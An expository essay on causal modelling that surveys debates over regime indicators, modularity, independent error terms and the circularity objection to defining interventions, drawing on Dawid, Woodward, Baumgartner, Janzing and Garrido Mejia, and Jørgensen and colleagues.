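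Suppose the supplement does nothing, and half of all people take it. Those who take it are more careful about their health, and their cholesterol readings average 120, compared with 140 for the others. In an honest trial, both groups would average 130. The company programs the software to subtract 10 from every treated person's reading and add 10 to every untreated person's, so the trial reports averages of 120 and 140. Readings given treatment are now the same in both regimes, and Y ⊥ F_X | X holds. Including X* in the graph would expose the fraud. Among treated people in the trial, those who would have taken the supplement anyway average 110, and the rest average 130.

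Dawid (2024), in *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, replies that the meaning of a regime indicator depends on the intervention it describes. Here F_X = 1 means "give people the supplement and rig the measurement", and the prediction is correct for that intervention. He also denies that ignorability always needs support from X*. For example, a medical device may be equally accurate in every hospital, although nobody "intends" a patient to have the condition it detects.

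Dawid is right about the logic. His notation can also separate the two cases without X*, by giving the indicator different values for a rigged trial and an honest one. But someone deciding whether to take the supplement needs to know whether the trial was rigged, and they could not learn this from the agreement between the two studies.

### A gap in Dawid's proof

Richardson and Robins also found a mistake in the proof of Dawid's general theorem. Suppose two thermometers always agree. Once we know either reading, learning the other doesn't change the chance of frost, but frost still depends on the temperature they both show. Dawid's proof made a step similar to concluding that frost is independent of both readings, with two regime indicators in place of the thermometers. That step could fail if the indicators were tied together, for instance if a hospital only ever imposed two drugs together.

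Dawid accepted the correction and said he was embarrassed, having warned against this fallacy himself in 1979. He repaired the proof by assuming that setting some variables never restricts how one can set the others, which he calls variation independence, and noted that Richardson and Robins also rely on this assumption. It fails for some variables, such as total cholesterol and its parts, because setting LDL and HDL also fixes the total.

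### What independent error terms add

Dawid, Richardson and Robins all object to a further assumption that users of structural causal models often make, that the error terms are independent of one another. Experiments can test only part of this assumption. The drug from the first section, for example, lowers blood pressure directly but also adds weight, which raises it. If the error terms for weight and blood pressure are independent, a patient's blood pressure on the drug, at any given weight, is independent of what they would have weighed *without* the drug. No experiment can check this, because nobody can take the drug and go without it at the same time.

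Richardson and Robins point out that the number of such assumptions grows extremely fast with the size of the model, and that most applications do not need them. The assumptions also allow researchers to calculate quantities that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could measure, such as the blood pressure that patients would have on the drug if each kept the weight they would have had without it. These quantities may be of interest, but researchers could not use trials to correct errors in them.

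This objection does not count against modularity itself, since equations can be autonomous even if their error terms are dependent.

Dawid would go further and do without potential outcomes. He compares them to creating a separate variable for every possible value of an unknown parameter in a statistical model, and asks, "Why would one ever do such a thing?" He concedes that they seem unavoidable for genuinely counterfactual questions.

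### One drawing, six meanings

In his survey *What Is a Causal Graph?*, Dawid describes several ways to read the same DAG. For the graph "treatment → recovery", they amount to the following:

| Reading | What the graph means |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Nothing, since any data fit it |
| Probabilistic with error terms | Nothing more, since one can always write recovery as a function of treatment and an independent error term |
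| Informal causal | Recovery does not affect treatment, and they have no common cause |
| Augmented, with an indicator for treatment | Recovery given treatment has the same distribution whether patients choose treatment or someone imposes it |
| Pearlian | The same, and setting recovery would not change how many patients have treatment |
| Structural causal model | In addition, the function for recovery and the distributions of the error terms are the same in every regime |

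Dawid recommends plain DAGs for purely probabilistic claims and augmented DAGs for causal ones.

### Modularity in different frameworks

Wang and colleagues compare structural equations, potential outcomes and causal DAGs. In each they separate the assumption that connects observation with intervention from the assumption that rules out confounding. They mention Dawid's framework without reviewing it, but the same division applies:

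| Framework | Connection between observing and intervening | No confounding |
|---|---|---|
| Structural equations | Autonomy: replacing the equation for treatment leaves the others unchanged | Independent error terms |
| Potential outcomes | Consistency: a patient who has treatment x has the outcome Y(x) | Given severity, the patient's choice is independent of Y(x) |
| Causal DAGs | Modularity: removing the arrows into treatment leaves the other conditional distributions unchanged | No unmeasured common causes |
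| Dawid's regimes | Distributional consistency: imposing a treatment changes nothing for those who would have had it anyway | Given severity, the outcome of an imposed treatment is independent of X* |

If Y(x) means the outcome when someone imposes x, the exercise course violates every assumption in the middle column and none in the right-hand column. The frameworks use different terms, but switching between them does not remove the need to ask whether people respond to an imposed treatment as they do to a chosen one.

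Potential outcomes make it easy to overlook this question, because Y = Y(X) looks like a definition. Dawid explains that it is little more than a definition when someone imposes the treatment, since Y(x) is then the name of the result, but that it is a "not entirely trivial modularity assumption" when people choose their own treatment. Wang and colleagues add that it requires a well-defined treatment. Obesity, defined as a body mass index above 30, is the classic example of a poorly defined one, because people can get below 30 through diet, surgery or illness, which affect the heart differently.

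According to Wang and colleagues, researchers who use structural equation models typically assume that interventions on all the variables are well defined, whereas those who use potential outcomes usually make assumptions about one treatment and one outcome. A researcher who uses potential outcomes to study whether a job-training programme helps people find work can therefore leave open what it would mean to intervene on participants' motivation.

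## The circularity objection to interventions, 2003 to 2025

In the exercise example, a hospital orders every patient to take the course and 50% recover, although the model predicted 70%. The order changed the mechanism for recovery, which looks like a failure of modularity. But Pearl defines an intervention on treatment as one that leaves all other mechanisms unchanged, so a defender of the model can reply that the hospital never intervened on treatment alone and that the result does not bear on the prediction. If this reply is always available, no experiment can count against modularity or any model that assumes it.

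Philosophers have discussed versions of this worry since at least 2003. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) proved in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that several reasonable-looking rules for deciding what counts as an intervention always make the reply available.

### Woodward's review and Pearl's reply

Woodward's *Critical Notice* (2003) calls Pearl's *Causality* a wonderful book and singles out its defence of a broadly interventionist treatment of causation, but objects to how Pearl describes an intervention. On Pearl's description, giving someone aspirin counts as an intervention on aspirin only if it leaves intact whatever mechanism connects aspirin to headaches. In a later passage that Jørgensen and colleagues quote, Woodward writes that "an obvious worry about circularity arises" from this requirement. People who do not yet know whether aspirin affects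 headaches cannot check that they have left any such mechanism intact.

In *Reply to Woodward*, Pearl (2003) welcomed the chance to clarify the notion of intervention. His framework can avoid a circular *definition* because it starts with mechanisms and defines an intervention as an operation on them, rather than defining causation in terms of interventions. But the hospital still needs to know whether its order is the operation in the model.

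### Woodward's own definition

Woodward's book *Making Things Happen*, which also appeared in 2003, defines an intervention on one variable *with respect to* another. Suppose a coin toss decides which patients receive a drug, and researchers want to know whether the drug affects recovery. The coin toss is suitable if it meets four conditions:

- It affects who receives the drug.
- It overrides everything else that would have affected this, such as the wishes of patients and doctors.
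- It affects recovery only through the drug.
- It is statistically independent of any other cause of recovery that does not work through the drug.

The drug is then a direct cause of recovery if some possible intervention of this kind would change the chance of recovery while other interventions hold the remaining variables in the graph fixed.

None of the four conditions mentions whether the drug affects recovery. Woodward therefore argued that the definition is not viciously circular, even though it uses other causal facts.

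Under Woodward's definition, the hospital's order in the exercise example fails the third condition because it affects recovery through the patients' effort as well as through whether they take the course. Researchers could discover this by watching the patients exercise, before anyone knows how many will recover, so they would have separate evidence that the order was not a genuine intervention. But the definition still rules out in advance any action that changes how patients respond to a treatment, since such an action has a second route to recovery. A genuine intervention therefore still cannot break the mechanism.

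### Baumgartner's regress

The philosopher Michael Baumgartner accepts that Woodward's definition is informative. It implies, for example, that a mental state cannot cause an action if nobody could change the mental state without also changing a brain state that affects the action by another route. But Baumgartner (2009) argues in *Interdefining Causation and Intervention* that nobody could use the definition to discover a cause in a finite number of steps.

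To establish that the coin toss is an intervention, researchers must know that it affects who receives the drug. By Woodward's definition, this means that some intervention on the coin toss would change who receives the drug. To establish that this second action is an intervention, they need a third, and so on. Another regress starts from the condition that the coin toss can affect recovery only through the drug. To check this, researchers must block the route through the drug with another intervention, which also needs checking.

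Woodward had answered a similar criticism by pointing out that we already know enough to be confident about coin tosses. Baumgartner agrees that we are confident but asks what justifies that confidence. A buyer can use a ring's price as a sign that the ring is gold, because a chemist could test it directly. But nobody could complete the corresponding test for even one intervention as Woodward defines it. Baumgartner concludes that our confidence must come from a different understanding of causation, perhaps one based on probabilities and the order of events.

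Researchers could also assume that a variable is an intervention. Suppose that I, Y and Z are independent of one another given X, and that there are no other independences among the four variables. Four graphs fit. In one, X is a common cause of the other three variables. In each of the others, one of those three causes X, which causes the remaining two. Assuming that I is an intervention on X leaves only the graph in which I causes X. Baumgartner grants that this is a remarkable gain but does not think it rescues Woodward's definition.

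The argument is convincing against anyone who treats the definition as a complete test procedure. It is less damaging to the definition itself, since a coin toss could satisfy the four conditions even if nobody has proved that it does. Baumgartner also exempts Pearl, who takes causation as a basic notion.

Another way to avoid the regress is to drop the conditions on interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* describes Reutlinger's proposal to ask what would happen if a small miracle set X to a new value. A miracle needs no causal history, so there is none to check. But nobody can perform a miracle, which leaves open which real experiments resemble one.

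### Starting from the actions

In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) describe a closed box with several voltmeters on the front, a knob below each, and unknown influences among the voltages. They ask how anyone could find out whether the third knob intervenes on the third voltage. Someone who can only turn knobs and read meters has to check that the knob affects nothing except the third voltage and that voltage's effects, which requires already knowing what those effects are.

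Opening the box may help, but tracing the wires from knobs to voltages is no easier than tracing those between voltages. Many variables, such as a country's gross national product, have no wiring to inspect. Many policies affect gross national product, and it is unclear which would be interventions on it. Or suppose that a woman starts to exercise for an extra hour a day and works an hour less. Her day still has 24 hours, so she could not have changed one activity alone. We might call this an intervention on exercise if she meant to exercise more, but Janzing and Garrido Mejia are reluctant to let causation depend on people's motives.

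They propose to reverse the usual order by first deciding which actions are elementary, then defining the causal graph as one in which each elementary action changes the mechanism of a single variable. In the barometer example, moving to the stormier town and stiffening the needle each change one mechanism in the graph with an arrow from pressure to needle, but two in the reverse graph. Suppose stiffening the needle lowers the chance of a low reading on low-pressure days from 90% to 70%. In the reverse graph, this changes both the chance of a low reading (from 34% to 28%) and the chance of low pressure given a low reading (from 79% to 75%). If these two actions are the elementary ones, pressure causes the reading by this definition.

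Modularity for elementary actions is now true by definition, but the claim that *some* graph fits a given list of actions can be false. The drawback is that causal direction depends on the list. Jørgensen and colleagues add that the definition requires an action for every variable, which can be too demanding. In the hospital, perhaps nobody can change how severe the patients' illnesses are, or how patients of a given severity respond to treatment. The model is useful for predicting the effects of treatment policies in exactly this case, yet its graph would not be causal by this definition.

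### Omar and Sofia

Jørgensen and colleagues open with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. Both are normally distributed with mean 0. A has variance 1, B has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. He is sure that they have no hidden common cause, but he does not know which causes the other. The data fit both of these models:

- A causes B: B = A + noise with variance 1
- B causes A: A = B/2 + noise with variance 1/2

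Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells Omar to set B to 5 and predicts that A will keep its old distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Omar makes three attempts:

| Attempt | A | B | Sofia's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Mean 2, variance 4 | Mean 0, variance 7 | B is not 5, so Omar should try again. |
| Second | Always 1 | Always 5 | Omar also intervened on A. |
| Third | Mean 0, variance 1 | Always 5 | The prediction was right, so A causes B. |

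The first verdict is fair, since Omar had not done what Sofia asked. The second is the problem, because her only evidence that Omar intervened on A is that A did not behave as she predicted.

If she had believed instead that B causes A, she would have predicted that A would have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 1/2. She could then have dismissed the third attempt too, by saying that Omar must have interfered with A, and asked him to keep trying. Her actual prediction amounts to "if you set B to 5 and A keeps its old distribution, then A will have its old distribution", which is true whichever variable is the cause.

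### Why every model passes

To make this precise, Jørgensen and colleagues separate the actions people take from the interventions in a model. They begin with a list of actions, each of which produces some distribution of the variables, and do not assume that a causal model generates these distributions. An *interpretation* then specifies which of the model's interventions, if any, each action counts as. A model is valid under an interpretation if every action that counts as an intervention produces the distribution the model predicts for that intervention.

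Sofia's interpretation counts an action as a given intervention if and only if:

1. each variable that the intervention sets has the distribution it prescribes, given that variable's parents,
2. every other variable has its old distribution given its parents, and
3. all the independences in the graph still hold.

If a model fits the undisturbed data, it correctly predicts the distribution produced by any action that counts as one of its interventions. That distribution splits into one factor per variable, by the third condition. The factors for the variables that were set are the ones the intervention prescribes, by the first condition, and all the other factors are unchanged, by the second. The product of these factors is the model's prediction.

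The proof holds whichever way the arrows point. Every model that matches the observational data is therefore valid for interventions too, and no experiment can rule any of them out. Conversely, an action that produces the predicted distribution meets all three conditions, so an action counts as an intervention exactly when the prediction comes true.

The three conditions are essentially those used to derive the truncated factorization: effectiveness, modularity and the Markov condition. In that derivation, they are claims about what happens when someone intervenes, and they could be false, whereas Sofia uses them to decide whether anyone has intervened.

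Suppose the hospital's treatment works equally well whether patients choose it or are assigned it, so 70% recover when everyone receives it. A rival model that reverses the arrow between treatment and recovery can fit the hospital's old records perfectly, but it predicts that 60% will recover no matter who is given the treatment. When 70% recover, the model's defenders say that the hospital must have intervened on recovery as well.

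Jørgensen and colleagues show that experiments can test a causal model's claims about interventions only if something other than the model's own success determines which experiment tests which claim. This qualifies the common view that such claims, unlike many counterfactual claims, can be tested by experiment.

### Four rules that force the circle

One might hope to avoid Sofia's mistake by choosing sensible rules for interpreting actions. Jørgensen and colleagues take for granted that an action must give the variables it sets their prescribed distributions. They then consider four further rules:

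- **Match:** if an action produces exactly the distribution that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **No double reading:** an action cannot count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- **No dependence on the list:** whether an action counts as a certain intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
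- **No new dependence:** an action that makes variables dependent when the graph implies they are independent does not count as an intervention.

Each rule seems reasonable, but together they lead back to Sofia's interpretation. In Omar's second attempt, A was always 1 and B was always 5. The model contains the intervention "set A to 1 and B to 5", which predicts exactly this result, so by the matching rule his action counts as that joint intervention. The intervention "set B to 5" predicts a different distribution for A, so by the rule against double readings, his action cannot also count as "set B to 5".

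The general proof works the same way. Suppose that an action counts as some intervention, *d*. Because the action creates no forbidden dependence, its result fits the graph, and some intervention in the model, *b*, would produce exactly that result, if necessary by giving every variable a new mechanism. If *b* was not among the interventions under consideration, we can add it without changing the status of *d*. By the matching rule, the action also counts as *b*, so *d* and *b* must predict the same result, which is the one that occurred. An action can therefore count as *d* only if the prediction for *d* comes true.

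The proof depends on how flexible interventions are. If any result can be explained by changing enough of a model's mechanisms at once, a suitable *b* always exists.

### Three ways out

Making models testable requires giving up at least one of the rules. Dropping only the last rule does not help with a graph that has an arrow between every pair of variables, because such a graph already allows every dependence. Jørgensen and colleagues have only an artificial alternative to the third rule, and they do not expect it to be useful. The more promising options are to drop the matching rule, the rule against double readings, or both.

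One reply to the circularity objection is to admit only perfect interventions, which make a variable independent of its parents. A variable that still depends on its parents then counts as not intervened on, even if the dependence has changed. When the hospital orders everyone to take the exercise course, recovery still depends on severity, with a recovery rate of 30% for severe cases and 70% for mild ones. The order therefore counts as an intervention on treatment alone, and the failed prediction of 70% overall recovery refutes the model.

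Jørgensen and colleagues use total cholesterol as an example, with stylised numbers. LDL and HDL vary independently, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a heart disease score averages 2 × LDL − HDL. In observational data, the score rises by half a point per unit of total cholesterol, so a model in which the total causes the disease predicts that raising the total by one unit will raise the score by half a point. But a drug that raises average LDL by one unit raises the total by one and the score by two. The model is wrong, and a researcher could discover this without knowing that the total has parts. On Sofia's interpretation, the drug would have counted as an intervention on both the total and the disease.

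This option excludes soft interventions. An information campaign that persuades more patients with mild illnesses to choose treatment would not count as an intervention on treatment, because the choice would still depend on severity. It can also lead us to reject a good model. If the hospital treats everyone and hires better nurses on the same day, more patients will recover than the model predicts. Because recovery still depends on severity, it counts as not intervened on, so the failed prediction counts against the model even though the new nurses caused it.

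The second option is to allow more than one reading of an action. An action then counts as an intervention on a variable if it gives that variable the prescribed new distribution, whatever else it changes. Omar's second attempt counts as "set B to 5", as "set A to 1" and as both together. Sofia's prediction for "set B to 5" was wrong, so her model fails.

A model is safe under this interpretation if every possible action changes only one mechanism, which is close to what Janzing and Garrido Mejia require of elementary actions. But a correct model can fail when an action changes two things at once. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, A and B both have mean 0, and B rises by half a unit on average for each unit of A. Experiments that change each variable separately correctly establish that A causes B. If a later action raises both averages by one, it counts as raising A, so the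 model wrongly predicts that B will rise by only half a unit.

The set of possible actions can even reverse the conclusion about causal direction. Suppose that lamp 1 is lit half the time, and that lamp 2 agrees with it 60% of the time because lamp 1 affects it. Suppose also that the only available way to switch lamp 2 on causes lamp 1 to be lit 60% of the time, and the only way to switch it off causes lamp 1 to be lit 40% of the time. Setting lamp 1 also makes lamp 2 come on at random half the time. Each of these actions changes two mechanisms, but looks exactly like a change to one mechanism in a graph where lamp 2 affects lamp 1, so that graph passes every test and the original fails. The definition doesn't exclude such a coincidence, though it would be strange.

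Some sets of variables have no valid graph under this interpretation. Total cholesterol and heart disease are correlated, so a graph of the two needs an arrow, but in the stylised example neither direction predicts the effects of all possible changes in LDL and HDL. Dawid had called it a strong assumption that some causal DAG represents a system. This result makes the assumption definite by showing that it is false for some sets of variables.

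One way to decide what counts as an intervention is to prefer the simplest action. Suppose someone who rarely exercises wants to know how smoking a pack of cigarettes in a week would affect their heart. Researchers pay similar people to do so, but some of them take up running to compensate. It seems wrong to count smoking and running together as an intervention on smoking. Asking participants to keep everything else the same wouldn't work, because smokers have to carry lighters and take breaks, and any change in their hearts is what the researchers want to measure. A better reason to exclude the runners is that smoking *and* running is not the simplest way to take up smoking.

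This option requires a measure of simplicity, and the choice of measure can decide whether a model is right. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine six numbered positions, 1 to 3 on a person's left and 4 to 6 on the right. Odd positions bring a reward and even positions a penalty. Someone who picks a position at random is rewarded two times in three on the left and one time in three on the right. Does a model in which the side causes the reward correctly predict what happens if someone goes left?

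- If the simplest action is the least specific one, going left means choosing among positions 1, 2 and 3 at random. The model is correct.
- If the simplest action is the one that takes the fewest steps, and position 2 is the closest on the left, going left means going there. The result is always a penalty, and the model is wrong.

The measure of simplicity also has to come from outside the model, because using the model to count the mechanisms an action changes would make the account circular again. This option resembles David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which evaluates them by what is true in the possible worlds most similar to ours. Pearl considers it an advantage of structural models that they rest on mechanisms and do not need a notion of similarity. Jørgensen and colleagues reply that anyone who selects actions by their simplicity needs such a notion, and that using "do" for both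 an operation in a model and an action in the world hides this.

### Evidence from outside the model

All of these interpretations judge an action by the distributions it produces, and the last also uses a measure of simplicity. Experimenters usually also know, before a trial begins, that the coin flips that assign treatment are unrelated to patients' health. If treated patients do worse than the model predicted, the model's defenders cannot plausibly claim that the sickest patients were assigned to treatment because of their health.

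Randomisation removes one part of the circularity by ruling out, apart from chance differences, the explanation that patients who were going to do badly anyway ended up in the treatment group. *Giving* the treatment can still have side effects, such as the careless exercising. Researchers need separate evidence about those, for example from attendance records or, in a drug trial, from a dummy injection.

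Excuses of this kind are normal in science. In the nineteenth century, astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, then looked for it and found Neptune. They explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but the planet they proposed did not exist. In both cases, astronomers could check the excuse with a telescope. "Omar also intervened on A" would be a respectable claim if Sofia could point to a second knob that he had turned. It would be stronger still if, before he read the meters, they had agreed on the procedure and on what would count as turning a second knob.

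Janzing and Garrido Mejia's doubt still applies, since knowing what a knob affects is itself causal knowledge. But this knowledge is often easier to get than the knowledge researchers want. An engineer may be certain that a knob has no wire to A without knowing whether B affects A. The justification is then a regress instead of a circle. Each causal claim rests on others, as in Baumgartner's regress, and in practice researchers stop at claims that nobody involved has reason to dispute.

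It stops sooner in some subjects than in others. Jørgensen and colleagues regard artificial neural networks as an exceptional case, because the program specifies how each unit depends on the others, and what it means to intervene on one seems clear. In the experiments on immune cells, by contrast, researchers still disagree about which molecules the chemicals affected. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that protocols and background knowledge often settle implicitly what an intervention means, but they want researchers to write these assumptions down. They think this is especially important when a language model proposes experiments and a human scientist carries them out, since the scientist may interpret "intervene on B only" differently from how the model used it.

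### Naming the regime first

Dawid's regime indicators offer a simple way to do this. A researcher can define F_X = 1 as "the hospital orders every patient to take the course", which describes what the hospital does without mentioning any mechanism. The invariance that back-door adjustment requires, Y ⊥ F_X | (X, Z), is then false in the exercise example. A researcher cannot defend it by saying that the order was not a real intervention, because the assumption was about the order.

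The actions in Jørgensen and colleagues' framework play much the same role as Dawid's regimes, but Dawid has the researcher state in advance which regime the prediction concerns, whereas Sofia decides after seeing the data. The impossibility result does not apply to someone who chooses in advance, because they have already given up the matching rule. They still treat an order to take the course as that action, even if its results look exactly like those of another intervention in the model.

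The circularity can still return if the regime is described carelessly. If F_X = 1 means "every patient takes the course and nothing else relevant changes", a failed prediction again shows only that the hospital did not achieve F_X = 1. Dawid tends to take distributional consistency for granted, which carries a similar risk, since a defender could use that assumption to dismiss any order that changes how patients behave.

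Describing the regime by its procedure also limits the result to that procedure. If ordering patients to exercise fails, paying them to exercise might still work. To predict the effect of payment, a researcher has to give the indicator another value and find evidence that the recovery rates also hold under that regime.
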